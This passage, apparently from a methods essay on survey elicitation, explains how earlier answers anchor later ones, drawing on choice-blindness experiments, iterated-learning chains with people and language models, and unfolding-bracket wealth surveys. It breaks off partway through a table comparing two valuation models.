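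All these comparisons need a baseline for noise, which we can get by asking the same question twice while keeping the first answer from influencing the second as much as possible. In Chen and Risen's first experiment, for example, the two rankings given by students who chose last had an average correlation of 0.86, and none of these students gave the same ranking twice. If answers within an interview agree much more closely than independent answers do, memory or quotation is a likely reason, although repetition alone can't show which. People's repeated answers are never quite independent because they may remember the first one, but a language model can answer independently in separate fresh contexts. Even then, repetition misses any error that affects every answer equally, such as anchoring on a number in the question.

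### Secretly changing people's answers

Replacing a person's answer requires some deception. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Thomas Strandberg, of Lund University in Sweden, have used it in a series of studies. In the first, from 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the other photograph as if they had picked it. Many didn't object, and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

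Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned the first page over, a slip of paper with some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, leaving their ratings next to statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. Participants then read out and explained three of their answers, two of them reversed. They corrected about 47% of the reversals, sometimes only when asked afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view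 at least once. They noticed reversals more often when their original answer was 1 or 9, but still missed nearly a third of these.

Correction rates vary a good deal between studies. Participants in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* detected 40.5% of 264 altered answers, while those in *Self-delivered misinformation* corrected 61% of 161.

Whether the false answer affects later ones matters more for self-anchoring. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered the answers of 113 people to a survey of issues that divided the left and right. These participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers that they discussed. The experimenter then added up the answers to show which side each person favoured, and asked again how they meant to vote. On a 100-millimetre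 scale, their voting intentions moved towards the altered result by an average of 15.9 mm, compared with 1.7 mm towards the true result among 47 people whose answers they had not altered. But this shift combines the effect of the false answers with the effect of being told which side those answers favoured.

The clearest test is by Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In their first experiment, 140 people marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of schools to the state. They then went over four of their answers with the experimenter, after the software had moved two of the four, chosen at random, to the other side of the scale. Participants corrected 48.4% of the altered answers. They rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again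 about a week after that. After a few minutes, ratings of the altered items had moved 12.8 mm further towards the false answer than ratings of the unaltered items. After a week, the difference was about 4.6 mm. The average false answer was roughly 48 mm from the original, so the anchoring weights were about 0.27 and 0.10. Both weights include the answers that participants corrected. Strandberg and colleagues report that a second experiment, with 232 people, reproduced the findings.

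Strandberg and colleagues also report that attitudes shifted much more, by an extra 21.6 mm after a few minutes, when participants accepted an altered answer than when they corrected it. This comparison has the same flaw as the old studies of choice. People were less confident about the answers they went on to accept (56 out of 100, against 70 for those they corrected), so those attitudes might have been less stable anyway. Across all altered answers, having to give reasons for the false answer made no significant difference. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that it increased attitude change, but that difference appears only among accepted answers.

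### Whether people really miss the change

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the election study in Argentina, with 56 people face to face and 3,106 online. Participants again missed many of the alterations to their answers, including 55% of the alterations made online. But none of the 56 changed their vote. Online, 5% of people with altered answers changed their vote, compared with 3.9% of people with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants were also less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they did not ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues suggest that people detect the alterations without being aware of them.

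Perhaps they are aware of it and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between pairs of photographs on a computer, which later swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but when the researchers later explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, they correctly picked out 84%. They identified most of the swaps that they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised. Some said that they had assumed they pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment. (In the 2005 study of faces, participants reported only 13% of the swaps.)

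Eight swaps are far more than most of these studies use, and choosing a photograph differs from answering a political question, so the result may not carry over fully to the surveys. If it does, some participants who "accepted" a false answer were just being polite. Strandberg and colleagues' comparison of altered and unaltered items would still show that the false answer changed later ratings, because the software picked which items to alter at random. The reason would be less clear, because someone who noticed the change but defended the false answer anyway may have been persuaded by their own arguments or may have wanted to seem consistent in front of the experimenter.

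The shift isn't necessarily an error either, since people can have good reason to rely on an earlier answer. These experiments show that a record of an earlier answer can change a later one, but not that people rely too much on genuine records.

### When there may be no belief to distort

So far this section has assumed that a belief exists before the interviewer asks about it. Many psychologists doubt this, at least for some kinds of question, and think people construct an answer on the spot. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) argued that people's valuations are largely arbitrary at first, but later valuations are consistent with the first.

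In one of their experiments, 55 business students said whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. The 20% of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The students seemed to know which was worth more, but not how much either was worth.

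An experiment by Ariely and colleagues bears more directly on self-anchoring. They played three unpleasant sounds to 44 students. After each sound, they asked whether the students would hear it again for a certain sum, and then asked for the lowest payment they would accept. The sums were 10, 50 and 90 cents for half the students, and 90, 50 and 10 for the rest. By the third sound, everyone had considered the same three sums, but those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63. If only the latest sum mattered, the group that had just considered 90 cents should have asked for more. The first sum still mattered, probably through the price that the students had named after it.

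An earlier answer can push a later one away from it. Ninety students priced the same sound at three lengths. Those who started with 100 seconds asked for $3.78, and those who started with 600 seconds asked for $5.16. For 300 seconds, the first group raised its price to $5.56 and the second lowered its price to $3.65, since a longer sound should cost more. The prices made sense within each group, but the group that had started lower ended up asking for more. A researcher who only checked whether each student's answers were consistent would have missed the effect of the starting length.

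If the students had no price in mind beforehand, the first answer had nothing to distort, and w can't be defined, because its definition needs a distance from belief to anchor. But the evidence doesn't support concluding that people lack a prior belief for every kind of question. Attempts to anchor prices with openly random numbers have failed elsewhere, so the keyboard result may exaggerate how arbitrary prices are. In the experiment with 90 students, the anchor changed the price of the sound but not where students ranked it among annoyances such as missing a bus. The shift in Strandberg and colleagues' study faded, which also suggests that participants had earlier attitudes to return to, although they may have forgotten the false answers instead.

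Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person has a range of acceptable prices and that irrelevant influences can determine where in that range the answer falls. The same seems plausible for the ecologist. Her years of records may rule out 200 pairs and 1,200 pairs without favouring 620 over 580. An interview can then shift her answer within that range without contradicting anything she believes.

### Three baselines for distortion

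The researcher needs another baseline if there may be no exact belief to compare an answer with. Suppose two equally informed ecologists each estimate the number of pairs breeding on an island in spring, once near the beginning of an interview and again at the end. One interview starts with a question about 400 pairs and the other with a question about 1,000. The actual number is 560.

| | Interview starting at 400 | Interview starting at 1,000 |
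|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 576 | 696 |
| Final estimate | 580 | 690 |
| Final estimate minus first estimate | +4 | −6 |
| Final estimate minus average final estimate (635) | −55 | +55 |
| Final estimate minus true count (560) | +20 | +130 |

Neither interview did much harm when measured against the first answer. This baseline is easy to use, and no earlier answer can have influenced it. But it treats every later change as distortion, even when the respondent has remembered something useful. Worse, a respondent who copies her first answer every time gets a perfect score.

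The average over starting questions reveals the distortion, because the two final estimates are 110 pairs apart for no good reason. "Distortion" here means that the answer depends on something that should make no difference, so an answer can be distorted even if the ecologists had no exact figure in mind. The average is not necessarily what they "really" believe, because it depends on which starting questions the researcher chose. Starting at 200 and 600 instead would probably have lowered it. A person can take an interview for the first time only once, so with people the average has to come from groups. Researchers can repeat the interview with a language model from many starting questions, each time in a fresh context.

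Accuracy matters most to the agency, but it is unavailable for opinions and prices, and for forecasts it arrives late. A single error also mixes distortion with ignorance. The ecologist who started at 400 came closer to the true count, but only because the anchor happened to pull her the right way. With randomised starting questions and a known answer, a researcher can separate the two parts:

average squared error = (average answer − truth)² + variance of answers across starting questions

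In the example, this is 75² + 55² = 8,650. If the interview's result didn't depend on the starting question, the second term would disappear, reducing the total by about a third. The first term would remain, and it could also include self-anchoring if every starting question pulled the answers in the same direction.

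## How errors build up when answers determine the next question

Most interviews have more than two questions, so a distorted answer can distort the next one, which can distort the one after that. Whether the error fades or lasts depends on whether the first answer affects only the respondent's next answer, or also her belief or the questions she gets later.

### A series of answers

Suppose that an interviewer asks the ecologist, in several different wordings, what percentage of this year's chicks will survive. She believes that 40% will, but the first wording mentions a very good year on another island, and she says 60. If each answer pulls the next one towards it, her answers follow the equation

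y(t) = (1 − w)m + w·y(t − 1) + noise

where m is her belief, y(t − 1) is her previous answer, and the noise is a random slip that averages zero. This is the same weighting as for a single anchor, but it happens again at every question, with the latest answer as the anchor. If w is 0.4, her expected second answer is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48. The next two are 43.2 and 41.3. Each answer keeps only 40% of the previous error, so the pull of the first answer soon fades.

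Suppose that answering also changes what she believes, and that her belief moves a fifth of the way towards each answer she gives. After she says 60, her belief rises from 40 to 44, so her next answer is 0.6 × 44 + 0.4 × 60 = 50.4, which raises her belief again. Her answers fall and her belief rises until they meet near 45.9, and nothing in this example then moves her belief back towards 40.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Eventually |
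|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if her belief is fixed | 60 | 48 | 43.2 | 41.3 | 40 |
| Answer if her belief moves | 60 | 50.4 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 45.9 |
| Her belief after that answer | 44 | 45.3 | 45.7 | 45.8 | 45.9 |

In general, if her belief moves a fraction k of the way towards each answer, the permanent shift is k ÷ (1 − w(1 − k)) of the first answer's error. Here that is about 29% of the 20-point error, or 5.9 percentage points. Four of those points come from the first change in her belief, so they would remain even if w were 0.

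Random slips also cause larger errors when the belief moves. Suppose the slips have a standard deviation of 5 points. If her belief is fixed, her answers vary around 40 with a standard deviation of about 5.5, however long the interview lasts. If it moves, each slip shifts it permanently, and the shifts add up. The standard deviation of her belief is about 6.4 points after 20 more answers and about 13 after 80. Her belief would therefore wander even if her first answer had been right.

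The distinction matters because a researcher can deal with a fading pull by ignoring the first few answers. With a fixed belief, the expected average of the ecologist's first ten answers is 43.3, but without the first three it is 40.3. With a moving belief, dropping the early answers leaves an average of about 46. The later answers also agree closely, so they look trustworthy. Worse, the interview has changed the belief the agency wanted to measure, and the ecologist will take the new belief to her next meeting.

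The researcher can find out which has happened by asking again after the respondent has had time to forget her answers. When Strandberg and colleagues asked again about political attitudes a week later, about a third of the shift caused by a false answer remained. With a language model, starting a fresh context removes both kinds of shift.

### Is the pull proportional to distance?

The equation assumes that an anchor moves every answer by the same fraction of its distance from the belief. This is hard to check because the researcher needs to know the belief. Choplin and Tawney (2010), in *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects*, point out that asking for a number both before and after the anchor won't work because the first number will bias the second. They avoided this by asking people to give the first estimate as a mark on a drawing.

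Choplin and Tawney tested 160 passengers on Chicago's elevated trains. Each saw outlines of the Empire State Building and the taller Petronas Towers, and marked how high the Sears Tower would reach between them. Half then estimated its height in feet, which showed how marks corresponded to numbers. The other half first said whether the tower was taller or shorter than 1,367 feet, then estimated its height. Choplin and Tawney used the second group's marks to predict what they would have estimated without the anchor, and found that a weight of 0.47 fitted their actual estimates best.

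This shows that the anchor had a strong effect, but it is weaker evidence for proportionality, because Choplin and Tawney compared their equation only with one in which the anchor had no effect. They note that other theories predict other patterns. For example, if people adjust from an implausible anchor and stop at the first acceptable value, everyone with the same acceptable range should give the same answer, whatever they would have said without the anchor. The recursive model is best used to show how errors can accumulate, because its exact figures depend on proportionality, which may not hold.

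### Ratings in a survey

The model also works when each question is about something different, if m changes from one question to the next. *Modeling Anchoring Effects in Sequential Likert Scale Questions* (Hitczenko, 2013) fitted a model of this kind to a 2012 Federal Reserve Bank of Boston survey of American consumers. The 3,177 respondents rated eight ways to pay, such as cash, cheques and debit cards, from 1 to 5 on cost, security and four other characteristics. The survey randomised the order of three groups of payment methods (paper, plastic and online), which gave six possible orders.

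Hitczenko assumed that each rating came from an underlying opinion on a continuous scale. In his model, the first rating in a list depended only on that opinion, and every later one also depended on the answer before it. The estimated anchoring weights ranged from 0.04 for convenience to 0.12 for cost, with an average of 0.08. (Hitczenko's w is the weight on the respondent's opinion, so these figures are 1 − w.) The model with anchoring fitted significantly better for all six characteristics. In simulations without any anchoring, the estimated weight never exceeded 0.015.

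With a weight of 0.08, less than 1% of an error would remain two questions later. But even a small pull matters if one item always follows another. In every version of the survey, cheques came straight after cash, which had a high average rating for cost. Cheques averaged 3.86 for cost, and the model estimated that they would have averaged 3.65 without anchoring. Before this correction, cheques seemed to rate about as well on cost as payments by bank account number, which averaged 3.92, but afterwards there was a clear difference. A larger sample would not have removed the bias, because it affected everyone in the same direction.

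The model assumed that all respondents had the same anchoring weight, which seems unlikely. Depending on the characteristic, between 101 and 233 people gave all eight payment methods the same rating, far more than the model predicted. Some were perhaps trying to finish quickly. Leaving out everyone who gave identical ratings changed the weights by no more than 0.01, so they don't explain the result. A more serious problem is that Hitczenko randomised the items and not the answers. Someone who has just thought about theft of cash may judge the security of cheques by the risk of theft too, which would make the two ratings more alike even if the first rating itself had no influence.

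### How much is a second answer worth?

Researchers often average several answers to reduce noise, but this works less well when the answers influence each other. In the model with a fixed belief, the correlation between one answer and the next is w, the correlation between answers two places apart is w², and so on. These correlations increase the variance of the average of a long series by a factor of

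1 + 2(w + w² + w³ + …) = (1 + w) ÷ (1 − w)

So n answers carry about as much information as n(1 − w) ÷ (1 + w) independent answers with the same spread. For ten answers at w = 0.4, the formula gives about 4.3, slightly below the exact figure of 4.7 because the series is short. The exact figure for ten answers is 8.7 at Hitczenko's average w of 0.08, and 1.8 at w = 0.8.

A researcher who treats the ten answers as independent will therefore be overconfident. At w = 0.4, the margin of error around their average should be nearly 50% wider than the usual formula gives. Even the wider margin accounts only for random slips, so if the ecologist believes 40% and the truth is 55%, collecting more answers will not reveal the error.

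A second estimate from the same person helps a little. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people general-knowledge questions twice and found that the average of their two answers was more accurate than either answer alone. An immediate second answer gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and a second answer three weeks later gave about a third. Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 and again found that averaging helped, whether the second answer came immediately or three weeks later.

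The larger benefit after three weeks is what we would expect if people anchor on their first answer and gradually forget it. But they may also think of different facts three weeks later, which would help even without anchoring. Much of the overlap between a person's two answers also comes from ignorance that affects both answers, so we can't determine w from these results.

### A wrong answer early in a bisection

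In the recursive model, a later answer can correct an earlier one. Ordinary bisection doesn't allow this, because each answer permanently rules out part of the range.

Suppose that the ecologist's median for next spring's count is 840 pairs, and the possible range is 0 to 1,600. She has just told the interviewer that about 600 pairs bred last year. Her median already takes that into account, but with w = 0.2 the number still lowers her working figure to 792. When the interviewer asks whether the count is more likely to be above or below 800, she says "below".

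The interviewer then asks about 400, 600, 700, 750 and 775, and she truthfully answers "above" each time. The remaining range is 775 to 800, and the interviewer records 787.5. The range is 25 pairs wide, but her median is 40 pairs above its upper end. Further questions can only bring the result closer to 800.

If her median were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 800, she would have only a 1 in 32 chance of answering "above" five times in a row. A long run of answers in the same direction therefore suggests that the true value lies outside the range, so the interviewer should ask about 800 again.

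Some search methods allow for mistaken answers by giving every possible value a probability. Each new answer raises the probabilities of the values that fit it and lowers the others without ruling them out. Suppose the method assumes each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and "above 800" and "below 800" start out equally likely. One "below" makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of "below". If the interviewer asks the same question three times and hears "below" each time, the odds become 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1.

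That calculation is right only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose the ecologist repeats her first answer half of the time, and otherwise thinks again with the same 10% chance of a mistake. If the truth is "below", she answers "below" three times with probability 0.9 × 0.95² = 0.81. If the truth is "above", she answers "below" three times with probability 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.03. The odds are only 27 to 1. The search method would give a 0.14% chance that the median is above 800, when the correct figure is 3.6%. If she always repeated herself, the second and third answers would add no information, and the chance would still be 10%.

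Asking about slightly different numbers doesn't solve the problem. As long as 600 is on her mind, she will say "below" to 800, 810 and 820, and these answers are consistent with each other. A method that assumes independent errors treats that consistency as strong evidence. To get the uncertainty right, the method has to account for the effect of earlier answers on later ones, as some models of unfolding-bracket surveys do.

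### Feeding answers back on purpose

Some psychologists deliberately use each answer to produce the next question, a method called iterated learning. Under the right conditions, this reveals what the respondent believed at the start. For example, a computer asks how long a man who is now 39 will live. If the respondent says 80, the computer picks a random age between 1 and 80, say 52, and asks how long a man of that age will live. After enough rounds, the answers should no longer depend on the first age, and their distribution should match the respondent's beliefs about how long men live in general.

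*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves this for a chain in which each person learns a language from the one before. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data. They then see some data and use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities, which gives a posterior. The proof assumes that each learner picks a hypothesis at random, with a chance equal to its posterior probability. The learner uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner.

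If *h* is a hypothesis and *d* is the data, the central step of the proof is

sum over all *d* of P(*h* | *d*) × P(*d*) = P(*h*)

In words, if the hypotheses in the chain already occur as often as the prior says, another round of producing data and choosing a hypothesis leaves their frequencies unchanged. A chain that starts elsewhere moves towards the prior, because every learner applies the prior again while the starting value enters only once. The distance shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step, much as the first answer's error did in the recursive model. (Answers from the same chain are still linked, so, as Griffiths and Kalish note, they are worth fewer independent ones.)

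For this to work, the chain must be able to get from any hypothesis to any other in a limited number of steps, and it must not repeat a fixed cycle. The most common failure is a "sink", a state that the chain can enter but never leave. If there are several sinks, the starting value affects which one the chain ends in. Bisection fails the first condition by design, because once the ecologist has said "below 800", no later answer can bring 840 back. The lifespan questions differ because someone who has just answered 50 may next be asked about a man of 45, and can then answer 85.

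The learners must also know how the data were generated. In the lifespan example, the respondent should treat the man's age as a random point in his lifespan, because that is how the computer chose it.

### Chains with people

In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) ran such chains within individuals. They asked 35 people in Australia and the United States about eight quantities, including lifespans, the lengths of poems and baking times for cakes. Each person answered a chain of 20 questions about each quantity, starting from one of five values, and the computer mixed all 160 questions together at random. For lifespans, the starting ages ranged from 18 to 96.

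The starting values stopped making a detectable difference after one to four questions. Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the last ten answers in each chain with real statistics for six of the quantities. The answers were close to what people would give if they knew the true distributions and sampled from their posteriors, though the match was worse for the running times of films. People's answers also continued to vary with the question, whereas a rival theory predicted that people would settle on one number and repeat it.

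The experiment is good evidence that a chain can recover from its starting value, but the figure of one to four questions is probably too low. Only about seven people began each chain from each starting value, and the researchers used a strict threshold for significance, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of the starting value. They also acknowledge that they couldn't observe people's priors separately from how people chose their answers. A different prior combined with a different way of answering might produce the same results.

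Mixing the questions together probably helped by making it harder for people to remember their last answer about the same quantity. Self-anchoring could make people seem too certain without necessarily moving the centre of the results. In the simplest case, the data are almost uninformative, and an unanchored respondent would give a fresh draw from the prior each time. If each answer is instead a weighted average of a fresh draw (60%) and the previous answer (40%), the answers will have the right average, but their standard deviation will be only about 65% of the prior's.

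Most interviewers ask for a best guess, and Griffiths and Kalish show that chains behave differently when learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. In one of their examples, learners choose between two languages that call for the same response to some objects but not to others. Suppose the languages agree half the time and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. Learners who sample will end up using the first language with a frequency equal to its prior probability. If they always choose the more probable language, they will use the first one about 95% of the time, whether its prior probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so the chain still shows which language they favour but not how strongly.

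### Chains with language models

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4, running 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. For everyday quantities such as lifespans and baking times, the most common answers matched those from experiments with people. People tend to overestimate the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, and GPT-4 estimated them more accurately.

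In Zhu and Griffiths's coin experiment, GPT-4 saw how many of ten tosses had come up heads and predicted the number of heads in another 100. The computer then simulated ten tosses of a coin that lands heads at the predicted rate, and GPT-4 saw that result at the next step. More strangely, most chains ended close to all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths took this pattern as GPT-4's prior because experiments with people had produced it too.

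Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose that a model has no prior about coins and repeats the proportion it has seen, so that it predicts 70 heads in 100 after seeing 7 in 10. The simulated tosses will vary, and sooner or later all ten will be heads or all ten will be tails. The model will then predict 100 or 0, and the chain can never leave that extreme. On average, the proportion of heads doesn't change from one step to the next, so a chain that starts with seven heads has a 70% chance of ending at all heads. The model would appear to believe that coins are completely biased, but that result would come entirely from the researcher's procedure.

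Cui and Yu suggest rerunning the chains from different starting values. If the final distribution changes, it isn't a prior. They tried this on six models from 2024. The results for GPT-4o-mini depended on the starting value, almost exactly as they would for a model that repeats proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each gave similar distributions from every starting value, and none was concentrated at the two extremes. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so they have not shown that Zhu and Griffiths were wrong about it, but the coin result is no longer good evidence of a prior.

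A chain can pass this test and still give misleading results. GPT-4o ended at all heads from every starting value. Cui and Yu explain that it avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only sink. They don't think it expected every coin to land heads. For lifespans, all six models gave similar results from every starting age, which Cui and Yu took as a sign of sampling. But a model that answered 80 for every man under 80 would also do this without sampling.

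The same problem affects Zhu and Griffiths's most striking results, which are about the future. They gave GPT-4 a year in which AI reached human level and asked when it would become superhuman. The computer then picked a random year between 2024 and GPT-4's answer as the human-level date for the next question. The chains settled on a median of 2042. But a program that always added nine years to the date in the question would also settle on an average of 2042, wherever it started. That program contains an estimate of the gap between the two events but not of when either will happen, so the date would come from the rule for choosing the next question.

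## Yes-or-no questions whose amounts follow the last answer

In household surveys, too, the next number depends on the last answer. The questions take the form "is it more than X?", where X rises after a yes and falls after a no. Survey researchers call these unfolding brackets, because each answer narrows the range, or bracket, that contains the amount. *The Effect of Unfolding Brackets on the Quality of Wealth Data* (Juster, Cao and colleagues, 2006) dates the idea to 1984, when an American survey first used it to ask about wealth.

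The Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a large American survey of people in and near retirement, used brackets in 1998 to ask about shares. Interviewers first asked owners what their shares were worth. If an owner refused or didn't know, the interviewer might ask whether the amount was less or more than $25,000. The next amount was $2,500 after "less" and $125,000 after "more". After a second "more", it was $400,000. Unlike bisection, the method uses a few amounts fixed in advance and leaves a wide bracket.

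### Why surveys use brackets

Many people will not or cannot say exactly how much they own or earn. Hurd (1997), in *Anchoring Effects in the HRS*, mentions a 1991 survey in which 47% of married people who owned shares gave no value for them. Questions about earnings get an amount more often, but in the 1996 HRS 12.4% of earners did not give one. Vazquez Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest (2003), in *Nonparametric Bounds in the Presence of Item Nonresponse, Unfolding Brackets, and Anchoring*, report that 73% of these people said whether they earned more than $25,000, and most of those who did also answered a second question.

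Even a wide bracket gives the researcher a lot of information. When a figure is missing, researchers estimate it from facts such as age and education. Hurd says such facts typically explain about 20% of the variation in the logarithm of an asset's value, while the bracket alone explains about 80%. Brackets also work over the telephone, where the interviewer can't show the respondent a card listing ranges.

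The starting amount may influence the answers, but researchers can't detect this by comparing people who answered in brackets with people who gave exact figures. In the first wave of the HRS, the average value of shares was $73,000 among people who answered in brackets and $59,000 among those who gave exact figures. The difference could be due to anchoring, or people with more money could be less willing to give a figure. To find out, researchers have to randomise the starting amount. In 1993, Kahneman called it "criminally negligent" to collect bracket answers without varying the anchors.

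### The AHEAD experiment

Hurd, McFadden and colleagues (1998) quote that remark at the start of *Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly*, which reports such an experiment. They ran the experiment in 1995 as part of AHEAD, a survey of Americans aged about 70 and over. They randomly assigned 4,855 people to seven versions of two questions, one about the household's total spending in the past month and one about money in savings accounts. The versions began with different amounts but could all lead to the same final brackets.

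Three versions began the spending question by asking for an exact figure, and 64% of people gave a usable one. In the other four, interviewers began with the bracket questions, and 94% of people answered every one they were asked. The table shows median spending in those four versions and median savings in all seven. The savings figures include only people who said they had savings.

| First amount | Median monthly spending | Median savings (to the nearest $100) |
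|---|---|---|
| $500 | $895 | – |
| $1,000 | $1,146 | $11,800 |
| $2,000 | $1,415 | $12,500 |
| $5,000 | $1,455 | $11,600 |
| $10,000 | – | $19,100 |
| $20,000 | – | $19,800 |
| $50,000 | – | $24,700 |
| $200,000 | – | $19,500 |

Starting at $5,000 instead of $500 raised median reported spending by 63%, which Hurd and colleagues overstate in their conclusion as "nearly a doubling". For savings, the three lowest starting amounts gave similar medians, but starting at $50,000 gave a median about twice as high as starting at $5,000. The effect was smaller at $200,000, perhaps because few people find that figure believable as a guess about their own savings. For both questions, the differences between versions were far too large to be due to chance.

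Hurd and colleagues also estimated how the average logarithm of the answer changed with the logarithm of the first amount. The slopes were 0.235 for spending and 0.104 for savings, so doubling the first amount raised the typical answer by about 18% for spending and 7% for savings. These slopes would be the anchoring weights if anchoring explained the whole effect and each answer moved a fixed fraction of the distance to the first amount on a logarithmic scale.

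In a comment published with the study, the economist James Smith accepted the result but thought these two questions were probably among the worst cases. Few people know what they spent on "everything" last month, and Smith was not sure what counts as a savings account now that checking accounts pay interest too. He expected smaller effects for income or house values. He also joked that starting with high amounts would lower measured poverty.

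A higher starting amount sometimes made the answers more accurate. People in AHEAD who gave an exact figure reported median monthly spending of $1,000, but a more detailed survey of household expenditure put the median at $1,224 for households aged 70 or over, so older people seem to have underestimated their spending. Starting at $1,000 instead of $500 brought the median closer to the detailed survey's figure, but starting at $2,000 or $5,000 took it well above that figure.

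### How much of the effect is self-anchoring?

Hurd and colleagues randomised the first number but not the first answer, so the effect combines self-anchoring with ordinary anchoring on that number. The experiment can't separate the two.

Selection alone can make the result depend on the starting amount. Suppose someone has $50,000 in shares and makes an independent random error in each comparison. Whatever the interviewer has asked before, they have a 76% chance of correctly saying "more" to $25,000 and an 18% chance of wrongly saying "more" to $125,000.

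If the interviewer starts at $25,000, there is a 24% chance that this person says "less" and never hears the question about $125,000. The chance of ending above $125,000 is therefore 0.76 × 0.18, or about 14%, compared with 18% if the interviewer starts at $125,000. The chance of ending below $25,000 is 24% with the low start and 0.82 × 0.24, or about 20%, with the high start. The higher start gives higher results even though no number has changed the person's belief and they don't remember any earlier answer.

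An earlier answer can also affect whether people answer later questions. In AHEAD, 84% of people first asked for an exact figure eventually gave one or completed the brackets, compared with 94% of those who started with the brackets. Hurd and colleagues suggest that people who have just said they don't know are reluctant to guess.

### People who had already given a figure

Hurd's own experiment, in the 1996 HRS, comes closer to testing the effect of an earlier answer. Interviewers asked 7,387 people yes-or-no questions about the value of their homes, starting at $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000. Some were their household's "financial respondent", the person who knew most about its money, and had already estimated the home's value in the same interview. The others were these respondents' spouses or partners, who had not estimated it.

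The starting amount had no consistent effect on the financial respondents. Among the others, the median value rose from about $92,000 to $100,000 when the starting amount increased from $100,000 to $150,000. Starting at $50,000 gave much the same result as starting at $100,000.

Hurd's explanation is that giving an estimate had settled any uncertainty the financial respondents had, so they only had to remember their figure and say whether it was above or below each amount. If the figure was a guess, this would be self-anchoring, and it would have protected them from being anchored by the interviewer's number. But they probably also knew more about the value of their homes already. Hurd did not randomise who gave an estimate first, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowing more from the effect of having already answered.

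A change in the starting amount can also look like a change in wealth. Between 1992 and 1994, the HRS raised its first amount for checking and savings accounts from $5,000 to $50,000. The median balance stayed at $5,000 among people who gave exact figures, but rose from $5,000 to $10,000 among those who answered in brackets. For shares, the first amount stayed at $25,000, and the median rose by 44% among people who gave exact figures and by 25% among those who answered in brackets. The kinds of people who answered in brackets may have differed between the two years, so this evidence is weaker than that from the experiments.

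### A second price in valuation surveys

Economists use a shorter sequence to value things that people don't normally buy, such as cleaner water in a lake. They ask whether the respondent would pay a certain price, then ask about a higher price after a yes or a lower one after a no. They call this double-bounded valuation, because the two answers can place the value between two prices. A survey that asked only the first question would need a very large number of respondents, because each answer would give so little information.

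The method assumes that both answers come from the same underlying value. Cameron and Quiggin (1994), in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, found that the values implied by the first and second answers were highly correlated but not identical, and that treating them as identical could badly distort the results. Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, proposed that the first price changed people's valuations.

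In Herriges and Shogren's model, a respondent who would pay at most W answers the first question, about a price b₁, correctly. The price then shifts the valuation to

W′ = (1 − w)W + w·b₁

and the respondent compares later prices with W′. This is the usual anchoring equation, with the first price as the anchor. The idea is that people who are unsure what something is worth to them take the price as a hint. The first answer can be trusted because W′ lies between W and b₁, so it is on the same side of b₁ as W.

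Hurd and colleagues used a different model for AHEAD, called imperfect discrimination. The respondent has a belief q that never changes, but each comparison involves a new error. The respondent says "yes" to the k-th amount, bₖ, if

q > bₖ + eₖ

where the error eₖ averages zero and does not depend on earlier errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation sₖ, the chance of a yes is Φ((q − bₖ) ÷ sₖ), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the value in brackets. The amounts themselves are clear, but people may be unsure what to compare them with. For example, they may not know whether a retirement account counts as savings.

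Wrong answers to yes-or-no questions can look like a pull towards the number in the question. If the interviewer asks whether people have more than an amount that few exceed, few can wrongly say "no" and many can wrongly say "yes". Too many people then appear to be above a high amount and, for the same reason, too many appear to be below a low one.

### How the models differ on the second answer

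Suppose a visitor would pay at most $33 to see the seabird island. One survey asks her about $20 and then $35, and another asks about $50 and then $35. She should say "no" to $35 in both. The table shows what each model predicts if w is 0.3 and the errors have a standard deviation of $10.

| | Shifting valuation | Imperfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, at $20 | yes | 90% chance of yes |
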